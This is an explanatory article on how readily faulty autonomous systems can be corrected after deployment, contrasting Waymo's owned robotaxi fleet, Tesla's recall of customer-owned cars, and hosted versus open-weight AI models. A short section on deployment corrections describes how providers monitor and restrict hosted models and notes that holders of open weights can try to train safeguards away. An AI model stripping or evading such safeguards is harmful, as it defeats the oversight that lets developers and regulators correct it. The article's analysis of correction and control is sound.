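# Company-run fleets and individually owned autonomous systems: which are easier to correct when they misbehave

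## Who can still change a system after it is in use

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out tasks with little or no human direction. They turn out to have faults after they go into use. Some stay with the company that runs them. For example, a company that operates a fleet of robotaxis, which are cars that carry passengers with no human driver, decides whether each car goes out. Other systems pass to individuals, as when a family buys a car with software that steers and brakes, or a programmer downloads an AI model to a home computer. The people who understand the software best may then have no access to the misbehaving copy.

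Retained control is the ability of a maker or operator to observe, change or stop a system after it goes into use, whoever owns it. A company may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a carmaker may be able to send new software to a car it sold years ago but have no way to keep that car off the road.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sorts driving technology into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system continuously helps with both steering and speed, while the driver remains fully responsible for driving (NHTSA, *Levels of Automation*). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so its user has to watch the road the whole time. Lambert (2026) reported that Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after Germany called the old name misleading (*Tesla drops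 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising from the driver's seat. Waymo's robotaxis use one. A handout from San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA's *Levels of Automation* (2023), classed them as ADS-operated cars intended to reach Level 4. At that level the system is fully responsible for the driving within a limited service area, and the people inside are passengers. Scientific American's *‘Robo-Taxi Takeover’ Hits Speed Bumps* (2023) described how the cars work. Each car carries a very detailed map of its area and cannot leave that area. Cameras, sound detectors and laser sensors place the car on the map and detect traffic, pedestrians and roadworks, and software predicts what everyone nearby will do next. If the car gets stuck, a worker in a control center can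 provide remote assistance, which means advising the car without driving it directly.

Level 3 lies between the two. The system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request.

In NHTSA's chart, "responsible" refers to the task of driving, not to who pays or answers in court after a crash. NHTSA lists liability and insurance among the questions policymakers are still working on. It also notes that consumers cannot yet buy a Level 4 vehicle. This complicates any comparison between company fleets and private cars, because the robotaxis Americans ride in are Level 4 while the cars they buy are Level 2. If a robotaxi fault proves quicker to correct, that may be because one company holds all the cars, but it may also be because no driver is involved. After a Level 2 crash, investigators have to establish both what the software did and whether the driver was watching.

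### How a US recall works

In US law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect together with a free remedy, and the vehicle does not have to be taken anywhere. Recalls are routine, and NHTSA processed 1,073 of them in 2024, covering more than 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, according to its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026).

The procedure begins with a defect report. The federal rule, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), requires the maker to file it within five working days after the maker or the agency determines that a defect relates to safety. The report identifies the vehicles, estimates what share of them have the defect, describes the risk and sets out the maker's program for a remedy. It also gives a chronology of the warranty claims, field reports and other events that led to the determination.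 The chronology matters because the five days start only at the determination, which may come months after the maker began studying the problem.

The maker must then send each registered owner a first-class letter about the recall within 60 days of notifying NHTSA, even if it has no remedy yet. Makers buy most of the addresses from firms that compile state registration records, and these become outdated as cars change hands. In *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025), NHTSA proposed requiring electronic notice as well as the letter. Some cars already show recall messages on the dashboard screen, typically when the car starts and again every seven days if the driver does not dismiss them.

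The repair is free, but the owner usually has to make time for it. NHTSA cannot force a private owner to accept the repair, but it can press the maker to try harder and can order more notices.

The maker must then file at least eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones for each recall, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). For example, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V817* (2026) shows that by the end of the first quarter, International Motors had remedied 92 of the 678 vehicles it recalled for a faulty electronic control unit. The completion rate, or the share of recalled vehicles that have received the remedy, averaged 65.8 percent for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022.

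A completion rate measures the share of recalled cars that have received the remedy, but not whether the remedy works. If the remedy appears inadequate or the recall's scope appears too narrow, NHTSA can open an investigation called a recall query, according to *Q & A about Q’s*, an analysis by the consultancy Stout. (A low completion rate may lead to a different inquiry, the audit query.) NHTSA tries to finish a recall query within eight months, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, which is a long time for software that its maker may revise every few weeks.

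An over-the-air update is new software that a maker sends to a vehicle wirelessly, without a workshop visit. It can be the remedy in a recall, because a maker must report a safety defect however it fixes it. If a maker finds that its software sometimes lets cars roll through stop signs, it must file a report and write to owners even if it can correct every car overnight, so some owners will get the letter after their car has been fixed. An update that adds a game to the dashboard screen needs no filing. Other updates are harder to classify. When a maker improves the way its cars brake, it has to decide whether the old behavior was a safety defect or merely worse than the new.

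The federal rule applies to vehicles "transported beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", wording that fits a car whose behavior no longer changes once it leaves the factory. A manufacturer that can update its cars remotely regains some of that control. A robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet never loses it, so it can largely skip the search for owners and their addresses, which takes up much of an ordinary recall.

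### Hosted and open-weight models

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer sets by training. Anyone with those numbers and a suitable computer can run the model.

A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. Since every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can change what all users get at once. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when a hosted model proves dangerous. The developer can block particular users, limit how much output anyone gets in an hour, filter answers, remove features, or forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes ones. As a last resort, it can shut the model down. The framework is advice to developers, based in part on how cybersecurity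 teams handle incidents.

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" on them. The developer can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but old copies keep working as before, and a user who dislikes a safeguard can try to train it away. However, the holder of an open-weight model can repair it without waiting for the developer and can keep a version that works, while the user of a hosted model has to take whatever version the provider currently serves, even if it is faulty.

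Many people use open-weight models through a third-party host, a company that runs the published weights on its own machines and sells access. The host can control its own customers' use of the model in most of the ways that the provider of a hosted model can. It can filter the output, block an account, return to an earlier version, or withdraw the model. The developer who trained the model can do these things only by persuading the host or holding it to a contract. A correction by one host affects only that host's customers, and they can avoid it by moving to another host or downloading the weights.

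A developer can also lose the ability to correct a closed model if it lets a business partner hold a copy of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues advise care with such arrangements, since corrections work only while the model remains under the developer's control.

### Five steps of correction

Cars and AI models have different regulators and industry practices, but correcting either one takes the same five steps: noticing a fault, reporting it, repairing it, checking the repair, and stopping the system if the repair fails.

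Noticing a problem means connecting an incident with the system that caused it. An operator with good records may see a pattern across thousands of trips or conversations that no single user could see. But the operator may also overlook the pattern, in which case the first report comes from a passenger, a police officer or a journalist.

Reporting informs someone who can act on the fault, and often an outside body as well. For US vehicles, this happens through defect reports and separate mandatory reports of certain crashes. A fault can go unreported even when many people know about it, if none of them has a reason or a duty to report it.

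Correcting a system in use takes two steps. Engineers first find the cause and write a fix, or choose an earlier version to roll back to. The replacement then has to reach the copies in use. This second step is small for a hosted model. For a car, it may depend on a wireless connection or a dealer appointment, and for downloaded weights, it depends on whether each holder installs the replacement.

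As the recall procedure shows, checking a fix means finding out whether the copies received it and whether it cured the fault. Confirming the cure is harder, because a rare fault can by chance not recur for weeks even if the fix failed.

If a repair fails or will take too long, the remaining option is to stop the system. A robotaxi company can park its cars and a provider can switch off its model, though either will hesitate. O'Brien and colleagues point out that customers come to depend on a model, and that a developer who withdraws one may lose ground to less careful competitors. For private cars, the state may have the power to stop them. In Germany, NHTSA notes, an owner who ignores a recall can lose the vehicle's registration, and Australia and Japan for a time refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata air bags, whose inflators could explode. These measures didn't require the maker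 to have any access to the car, but they did rely on the car being registered, and a model file on a private computer has no registration.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the sequence with an invented case. A company raises the number of requests that customers may send its model each hour. Users find that the model can now run for long stretches as an autonomous agent, and some of them use it for political sabotage. Although the company has every technical means of control, its security team learns of the misuse from press reports. The team restores the old limit for everyone except customers with safety-critical uses and tells the authorities. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking.

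### Ownership and retained control

The arrangements in the table differ in who holds the copy and who can reach it.

| Arrangement | Examples | Who can change the software | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company owns and runs every copy | Robotaxi; hosted model | The company | The company |
| The customer owns the copy, but the maker keeps an update channel | Most connected cars | The maker, while the channel works | The owner; the maker may be able to disable a feature by update |
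| The customer holds a copy the maker cannot reach | Copies of openpilot, driver-assistance code that anyone can download and alter; downloaded open weights | Whoever holds the copy | Whoever holds the copy |

Open weights on a third-party host fit both the first and last rows, because the host fully controls the copy it runs and the developer has no control over it.

Being able to correct a system doesn't guarantee correcting it well. A company that fully controls its fleet can miss a fault or send a bad repair to every car on the same night. An owner who controls a single copy can at least decline an update that has caused trouble elsewhere. How often either happens has to be judged from the cases.

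Legal ownership and retained control can also belong to different parties. Leasing is a familiar, mild example, in which one party owns the car and another drives it. Under the federal recall rule, the leasing company must keep a list of the customers to whom it has passed on a recall notice. Tesla plans to separate ownership from control further. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company intends to let owners add their own cars to its managed Robotaxi fleet from the second quarter of 2027. Tesla would run the operation, and the cars would drive themselves unsupervised only where the service already operates, which in October 2026 meant parts of six US metropolitan areas. Tesla has missed earlier dates for unsupervised driving in customers' cars, so this one may slip too. If the plan goes ahead, a car that joins the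 fleet will move from the second row of the table to the first while keeping the same owner.

Tesla may also sell customers its Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, before the end of 2026. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) notes that buyers would not be able to use the car at all, so they would have little beyond legal title. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model may keep the copyright and attach license terms to every download, yet still be unable to change any of the copies.

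## Waymo's school-bus fault: a fleet repaired in twelve days, and the violations that followed

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Drivers in Texas must then stop and wait until the bus moves off, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly failed to wait. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, owned every car involved and could send new software to all of them, so it retained about as much control as a company can. It repaired the whole fleet in twelve days, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses.

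### How an update created the fault

The most detailed account of the cause is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote and filed. Waymo had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. If the software calculates that the car is holding one up, it moves the car. It bases this calculation partly on a prediction of what the other vehicle is about to do.

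On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a changed method for predicting what other road users intend. After that, an encounter with a school bus could go wrong in the following way:

1. The car came up to a bus with its lights flashing and slowed or stopped, as it should.
2. While the car waited, the software calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The software gave clearing the way priority over staying put.
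4. The car drove on, although the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The new method may have led the software to predict that the bus would pull away, but Waymo did not say so. It did say that the rule about priority vehicles was older than the August release and had not caused this behavior before. The fault came from the old rule and the new predictions acting together, so engineers who tested only the predictions could easily have missed it.

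One of the violations NewsNation described fits this pattern. On 14 November, a bus camera in Austin recorded a Waymo car stopping while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerating before the student was out of the road.

Waymo had also introduced the fault through a software update, in August. It estimated that all 3,067 vehicles in the recall had the defect, because all ran the new software. If the cars had belonged to private owners, some might have put off the update and kept the older, safer behavior around buses.

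The fault was also rare enough for a trial to miss. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation, said Waymo drove about two million miles a week. That is roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Cameras and police miss some violations, so the true rate was higher, but a company could still run a new release in a few dozen cars for weeks without seeing a violation.

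### Fifty-six days from first event to full repair

| Date | Event | Days since first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software that contains the fault | −33 |
| 22 September | A car drives on past a school bus, in the first event that Waymo later ties to the fault | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix | 38 |
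| 5 November | The first cars receive it | 44 |
| 17 November | The last cars receive it | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report | 79 |

Delivering the repair took 12 of the 56 days. Waymo needed the other 44 to recognize the pattern, find the cause, write new software and test it. Owning the fleet helps with some of that work because the company has every car's data, but diagnosis still takes time.

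The repair took 12 days partly because Waymo chose to update the cars in stages, even though it issued the fix as a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule. A staged release gives engineers a chance to catch a bad repair before every car has it. In this case, it also left some cars with the known fault for up to 12 days longer than others.

Waymo wrote new software rather than rolling the fleet back to the version from before August. A rollback might have been quicker, but it would have removed whatever else the August release had improved. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, NHTSA asked whether each changed component could be swapped with earlier versions.

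Waymo had repaired every car at least 23 days before it filed the recall, so the report contains no plan for reaching anyone. Waymo owned all the cars, so it had no other owners or dealers to notify, and it knew which software each car was running.

The recall also put the fault on the public record. Without it, outsiders would have known that Waymo's cars passed school buses but not why. However, Waymo decided on the recall late. On 24 November, a week after the last car had received the fix, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation was still asking Waymo by email whether a fix existed and whether the company would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board, an internal committee, decided on the recall eight days later, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly.

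### Three ways of finding the same problem

Waymo's own monitoring picked up the event of 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Nobody issued a ticket. At the time it was one odd event among millions of miles of driving, and Waymo recognized it as the first of a series only after engineers looked into a rise in such events during October.

NHTSA learned of the problem from media reports, which it listed as the reason for its investigation, and it recorded no reports from the manufacturer. A video from Atlanta, also dated 22 September, showed a Waymo car coming out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. The agency estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars, about a third below the actual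 number, and inferred from the cars' mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

It is not clear whether the video shows the same event that Waymo's monitoring detected. The dates match, but one car slowed to 5 mph and the other stopped. Waymo also explained the Atlanta incident differently, telling KXAN, the Austin television station whose report NewsNation carried, that the bus was blocking the driveway the Waymo car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible to the car.

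Either way, NHTSA depended on a bystander with a phone to learn of the violations, because Waymo had to report only certain crashes and its cars had not hit anyone while passing a bus. When a Waymo car struck a child near a California school in January 2026, the company's crash report prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) found the problem in a third way, through its bus cameras. Its bus drivers had not reported anything. After the news from Atlanta, the district reviewed the footage and found a string of violations going back to the first week of the school year, FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reported. All 519 of the district's buses have cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless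 Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

These cameras also gave Waymo a source of fault reports from outside the company. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* noted that the district mails each citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a robotaxi is Waymo. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo had paid every ticket on time and so must have known what its cars were doing. Payment doesn't quite prove that, because an office that handles fines can pay a ticket without any engineer hearing of it. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo, among other things, how it first learned of each incident.

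The district's count also suggests that the recall covered only part of the problem. Its cameras recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the Austin violations had either another cause or one that Waymo had not established. Some of the videos also show behavior that differs from Waymo's report, which describes cars that stopped, or began to, and then set off again. In the videos, KXAN saw some cars that never stopped for the bus and others that drove past the first stop arm before halting abruptly beside the bus.

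### The request to keep cars away from school buses

The district first wrote to Waymo on 29 October, when it had counted 12 violations. It asked for $2,100 in outstanding fines and for immediate action. On 5 November, the day the first cars received the hotfix, Waymo answered that it had made software updates to improve how its cars behaved around school buses.

Five more violations followed. On 20 November the district's lawyers argued in a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Their evidence at that point was weaker than they thought, because the latest violation on their list dated from 14 November, three days before Waymo finished updating the fleet. The cars involved may still have had the old software. But Waymo had helped create the confusion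 by offering reassurance on the first day of a 12-day rollout.

The letter demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. That would have taken the cars off the road for just over eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's school district made a similar request.

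Waymo refused and told KXAN that the updates had meaningfully improved its cars' performance. The company did not answer when Reuters asked why it would not pause near schools, according to the Reuters text in the AI Incident Database. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* that Waymo announced the recall in early December and claimed that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

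If that claim is true, it is a reasonable argument against a pause, because some of Waymo's passengers would have traveled in cars with human drivers instead. Human drivers in Austin also pass school buses illegally, and often. The district mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds between August and late November, and Waymo's 19 come to about 0.3 percent of that total. However, the comparison means little without knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus. Waymo's chief safety officer also said that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure favors Waymo, but it doesn't measure how often its cars pass school buses illegally, which they can do many times without injuring anyone.

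Speaking for the district, Pickford told The Texas Tribune that people tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket normally corrects one driver, but ticketing a Waymo car changes nothing until engineers revise the software. Because the cars all run much the same software, a revision can then change the whole fleet. The district was asking Waymo to keep the cars away from its buses until the software was fixed.

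Nobody else stopped them. Texas has barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017, and a new state authorization system was not due to begin until the end of May 2026. In her email of 24 November, Topka asked whether Waymo had stopped operating at the times the district had named, or planned to, but she did not tell it to. In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA threatened fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, but only if Waymo failed to answer its questions.

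Waymo was technically able to suspend part of its service. In 2026 it restricted freeway driving before it had a fix for a separate fault, according to a later recall report published by NHTSA. So the refusal in Austin reflected a judgment about risk and cost, made by a company that stood to lose fares if it suspended service.

### Violations after the repair

By 17 November, every car in the fleet had the new software. The first evidence of whether the repair worked came two weeks later.

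On 1 December a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, wrote that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Unlike the five violations in early November, this one can't be explained by a car still waiting for its update.

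The district then offered Waymo a practice session with school buses in a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for the four-hour session, School Transportation News reported. Waymo described the work as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" in a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This sounds like work on a different weakness from the one in the recall, which dealt with cars that yielded to a bus and then drove on. Data on light patterns would help a car recognize that the signals are on. Two or three more violations followed the session, according to the district's head of transportation, Kris Hafezizadeh.

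More is known about one violation after the repair because it was investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that examines accidents and issues safety recommendations. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather. A school bus coming the other way had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

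The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car went by. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Another car followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them presumably driven by people, and there was no crash.

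The fault described in the recall does not seem to have contributed to the incident. The car stopped and waited for an answer instead of moving off to clear the way. The error came from the human check that Waymo had added for cases in which the software is unsure. New driving software cannot by itself stop a worker from giving a wrong answer. Waymo could train its workers differently, show them a better view of the scene, or program the car to stay put whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the worker replies. NHTSA had already asked Waymo on 3 December, 40 days before the incident, what criteria the software and the remote workers used to decide that a car could pass a stopped school bus.

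Two days later, on 14 January, the district recorded a violation involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January and had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its account in March.

The repair still appears to have helped. Before it was complete, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. Over the sixteen weeks to early March 2026, the total rose from 19 to 25, according to Pickford, which is less than a third of the earlier rate even after allowing for school holidays. The numbers are small, and how much Waymo drives in Austin may have changed over the winter. Most likely, Waymo fixed one cause of the violations, perhaps the main one, and others remained.

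### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles that use Waymo's fifth-generation driving system (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026), about three-quarters of the company's fleet (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026).

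NHTSA opened the investigation because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, gave district figures of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. NHTSA's filing marks both the total number of incidents and the number the manufacturer supplied as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

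The repair did not fully fix the fault, since "most" of the incidents came after it, but without the count it is hard to tell how much it helped. The faulty release was in use for about three months before the repair was complete, and nearly a year then passed before the query opened. If incidents had continued at the same rate throughout, about four-fifths of them would fall after the repair. A share of 60 percent would therefore suggest a large improvement, and a share of 90 percent would suggest none. School holidays, the spread of Waymo's service to more cities, and uncertainty about which months NHTSA counted all complicate this estimate.

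Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny could not verify this. If it is accurate, it is good evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has cameras and a new school year had been under way since August. It is weaker evidence in cities where Waymo is cited only if a police officer happens to see the violation. The improvements may also include changes made after the recall. If so, a clean record since March would show that the later work succeeded, not that the November 2025 repair had been enough.

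NHTSA may already have the figures it needs to work out how often Waymo's cars failed per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the repair. In December 2025 it asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had, a number it could combine with the confidential count.

The query was still open in mid-November 2026. If NHTSA meets its eight-month target, the query will end around July 2027, and it may lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall. By then, Waymo's cars will probably be running software several versions newer than the repair under review.

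## Tesla's Autopilot recall: repairing two million customer-owned cars

Waymo could repair its whole fleet in twelve days because it owned every car. In December 2023, Tesla began a recall of 2,031,220 cars, most of which it had already sold. It could still update them over the air, and almost all eventually received the new software. Tesla meant the update to make drivers pay more attention, but within five months NHTSA was questioning whether it did.

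### Crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and slows behind other vehicles, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Like Full Self-Driving, it is a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

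The chronology in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) begins on 13 August 2021, when NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that often precedes a recall.

In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA analyzed 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. It set aside 489 because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 followed three patterns. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road where its tires had little grip, such as on a wet surface. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally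 switched off Autosteer by overriding the steering. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and the driver could easily believe that Autosteer was still on.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse by drivers had played an apparent role in them, but it also faulted the system. It compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it more, because it was easy to turn on and took more control of the car, yet had weak checks on the driver. Some drivers will predictably stop watching the road under those conditions.

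Only 12 of the 467 crashes reached NHTSA as owner complaints, while 421 appeared in mandatory crash reports or in the press. A driver who was looking away may not think of the crash as a fault in the car.

Tesla never accepted the agency's analysis, but after seven weeks of meetings it decided on 5 December 2023 to conduct a recall to resolve the investigation. This was nearly 28 months after the first investigation had opened. In its report, Tesla described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" and estimated that every recalled car had it, but maintained that "the driver is the operator of the vehicle". Waymo could not make this argument about its school-bus violations because its cars had no driver.

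### A remedy in five parts

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023 and planned to start sending the update to some cars at about the same time and to the rest later. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes five changes and the problem each addressed.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not realize that Autosteer has switched off | An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two. With the option on, an accidental steering override also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
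| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls, such as lights |
| Some drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Some drivers stop supervising later on | A one-week suspension after the system has forced Autopilot off three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
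| Warnings are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

These changes were all meant to alter what the driver did, so their success depended on how two million owners responded. None of them made Autopilot better at detecting obstacles or staying on the road.

### How far the update reached

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) contains the figures that Tesla submitted over two years.

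| Quarter | Cars remedied | Completion rate | Cars left |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
| April–June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
| July–September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
| October–December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% | 37,703 |
| January–March 2025 | 1,998,849 | 98.4% | 32,371 |
| April–June 2025 | 2,002,587 | 98.6% | 28,633 |
| July–September 2025 | 2,005,634 | 98.7% | 25,586 |
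| October–December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

The first figure is from about 110 days after the update began, so it does not show how many cars Tesla reached in the first week or two. Owners did not cause all of the early delay, since Tesla had said from the start that some cars would get the update later than others. Progress had nearly stopped by the end of 2025, with only 1,858 cars receiving the remedy in the last quarter. At that pace, the remaining 23,728 would take more than three years.

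The number of cars left unrepaired is nearly eight times as large as the whole fleet in Waymo's school-bus recall. Some of these cars are probably no longer on American roads. The oldest date from 2012, and of the two million recalled, a fair number must have been scrapped or sent abroad. Yet Tesla listed none as scrapped, stolen, exported or unreachable.

A completion rate of 98.8 percent is far above the 65.8 percent average for vehicle recalls. NHTSA attributes the low average mainly to the age of the cars. Owners of cars up to three years old regularly visit the maker's dealers for servicing and warranty work, and a dealer can do the recall repair at the same time. The completion rate for these cars is about 87 percent. Older cars are worth less, go to the maker's dealers less often, and change hands. In older recalls, up to 30 percent of the unrepaired cars get a new owner or address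 each year, and a pilot project that sent people door to door found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong. US law generally allows dealers to sell used cars with open recalls, though not new ones, so a used car's buyer may never hear of the defect.

NHTSA also cites a 2018 survey in which about 40 percent of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not responding to a recall.

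An over-the-air update avoids most of these obstacles because it goes directly to the car. An out-of-date address doesn't matter, and the owner doesn't have to drive anywhere. Many of the recalled Teslas were also relatively new, so 87 percent is a fairer comparison than 65.8 percent, though that still leaves a gap of about 12 points.

Tesla's other recalls suggest that the type of remedy accounts for much of the difference. After eight quarters, Tesla had remedied 99.3 percent of the 1.85 million cars recalled for software that might not detect an unlatched hood (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554*, 2026). Over the same length of time, it had remedied only 147 of the 194 cars, or 75.8 percent, recalled for incorrect air bags (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743*, 2026). Another air-bag recall had reached 74.9 percent of 487 cars after six quarters (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report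 24V967*, 2026). The air-bag recalls are tiny, and NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* warns against comparing recalls because parts shortages can delay some of them. But Tesla made all these cars and presumably has the same contact details for their owners.

Nearly all the recalled cars were repaired even though they were privately owned. Private ownership matters much more when someone has to bring the car in. A robotaxi company with a faulty air bag would also need a workshop, but it could order its cars there, whereas Tesla has to persuade each owner. The completion figures do not show whether Tesla's customers drove more safely after the update.

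### The recall query

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation and opened a recall query, RQ24009. The first reason given in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) was 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. The agency recorded no injuries in these crashes.

Twenty crashes among nearly two million cars do not prove that the remedy failed, since no set of warnings will prevent every crash. But the mix of crash types was similar to the mix before the recall. Nine of the 20 (45 percent) were frontal collisions, six (30 percent) happened on slippery roads, and five (25 percent) followed an accidental steering override. Among the 467 crashes before the recall, the shares were 45, 31 and 24 percent. The numbers are small, but this is roughly what one would expect if the remedy had made no difference, or had reduced all three types equally.

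Measuring the remedy's effect requires a crash rate, so NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles that cars had driven on Autopilot each week, with and without the remedy. Because the update reached cars at different times, the agency could compare the two groups over the same weeks, although owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers. NHTSA also asked when Tesla had sent the update to each car, when the car had installed it, and how often the system had suspended Autopilot. A manufacturer with no data connection to the cars it had sold could not answer these questions.

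The agency had also tested the remedy at its research center. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. A driver who taped over the camera might gain little from the stricter monitoring. The test was preliminary and covered only when warnings began, so it doesn't rule out improvements elsewhere, such as the larger text or the suspensions.

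The single-pull option, another part of the remedy, was meant to stop drivers from thinking that Autosteer was on when it was off, but owners of cars already on the road had to find it in a menu and enable it. Drivers could also turn it off again, and NHTSA's testers found that they could do so while driving. A car with the option switched off still counts toward the 98.8 percent. NHTSA asked how many cars had the option on each week and why Tesla had not made it the default.

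There is a reasonable case for asking owners before changing how their cars work. Someone who has pulled a control twice every day for years could be confused, perhaps dangerously, if an overnight update makes the car respond to one pull. That risk supports giving owners a clear explanation and a period of choice, but it is a weaker justification for a safety repair that an owner may never notice or that a driver can undo on the highway.

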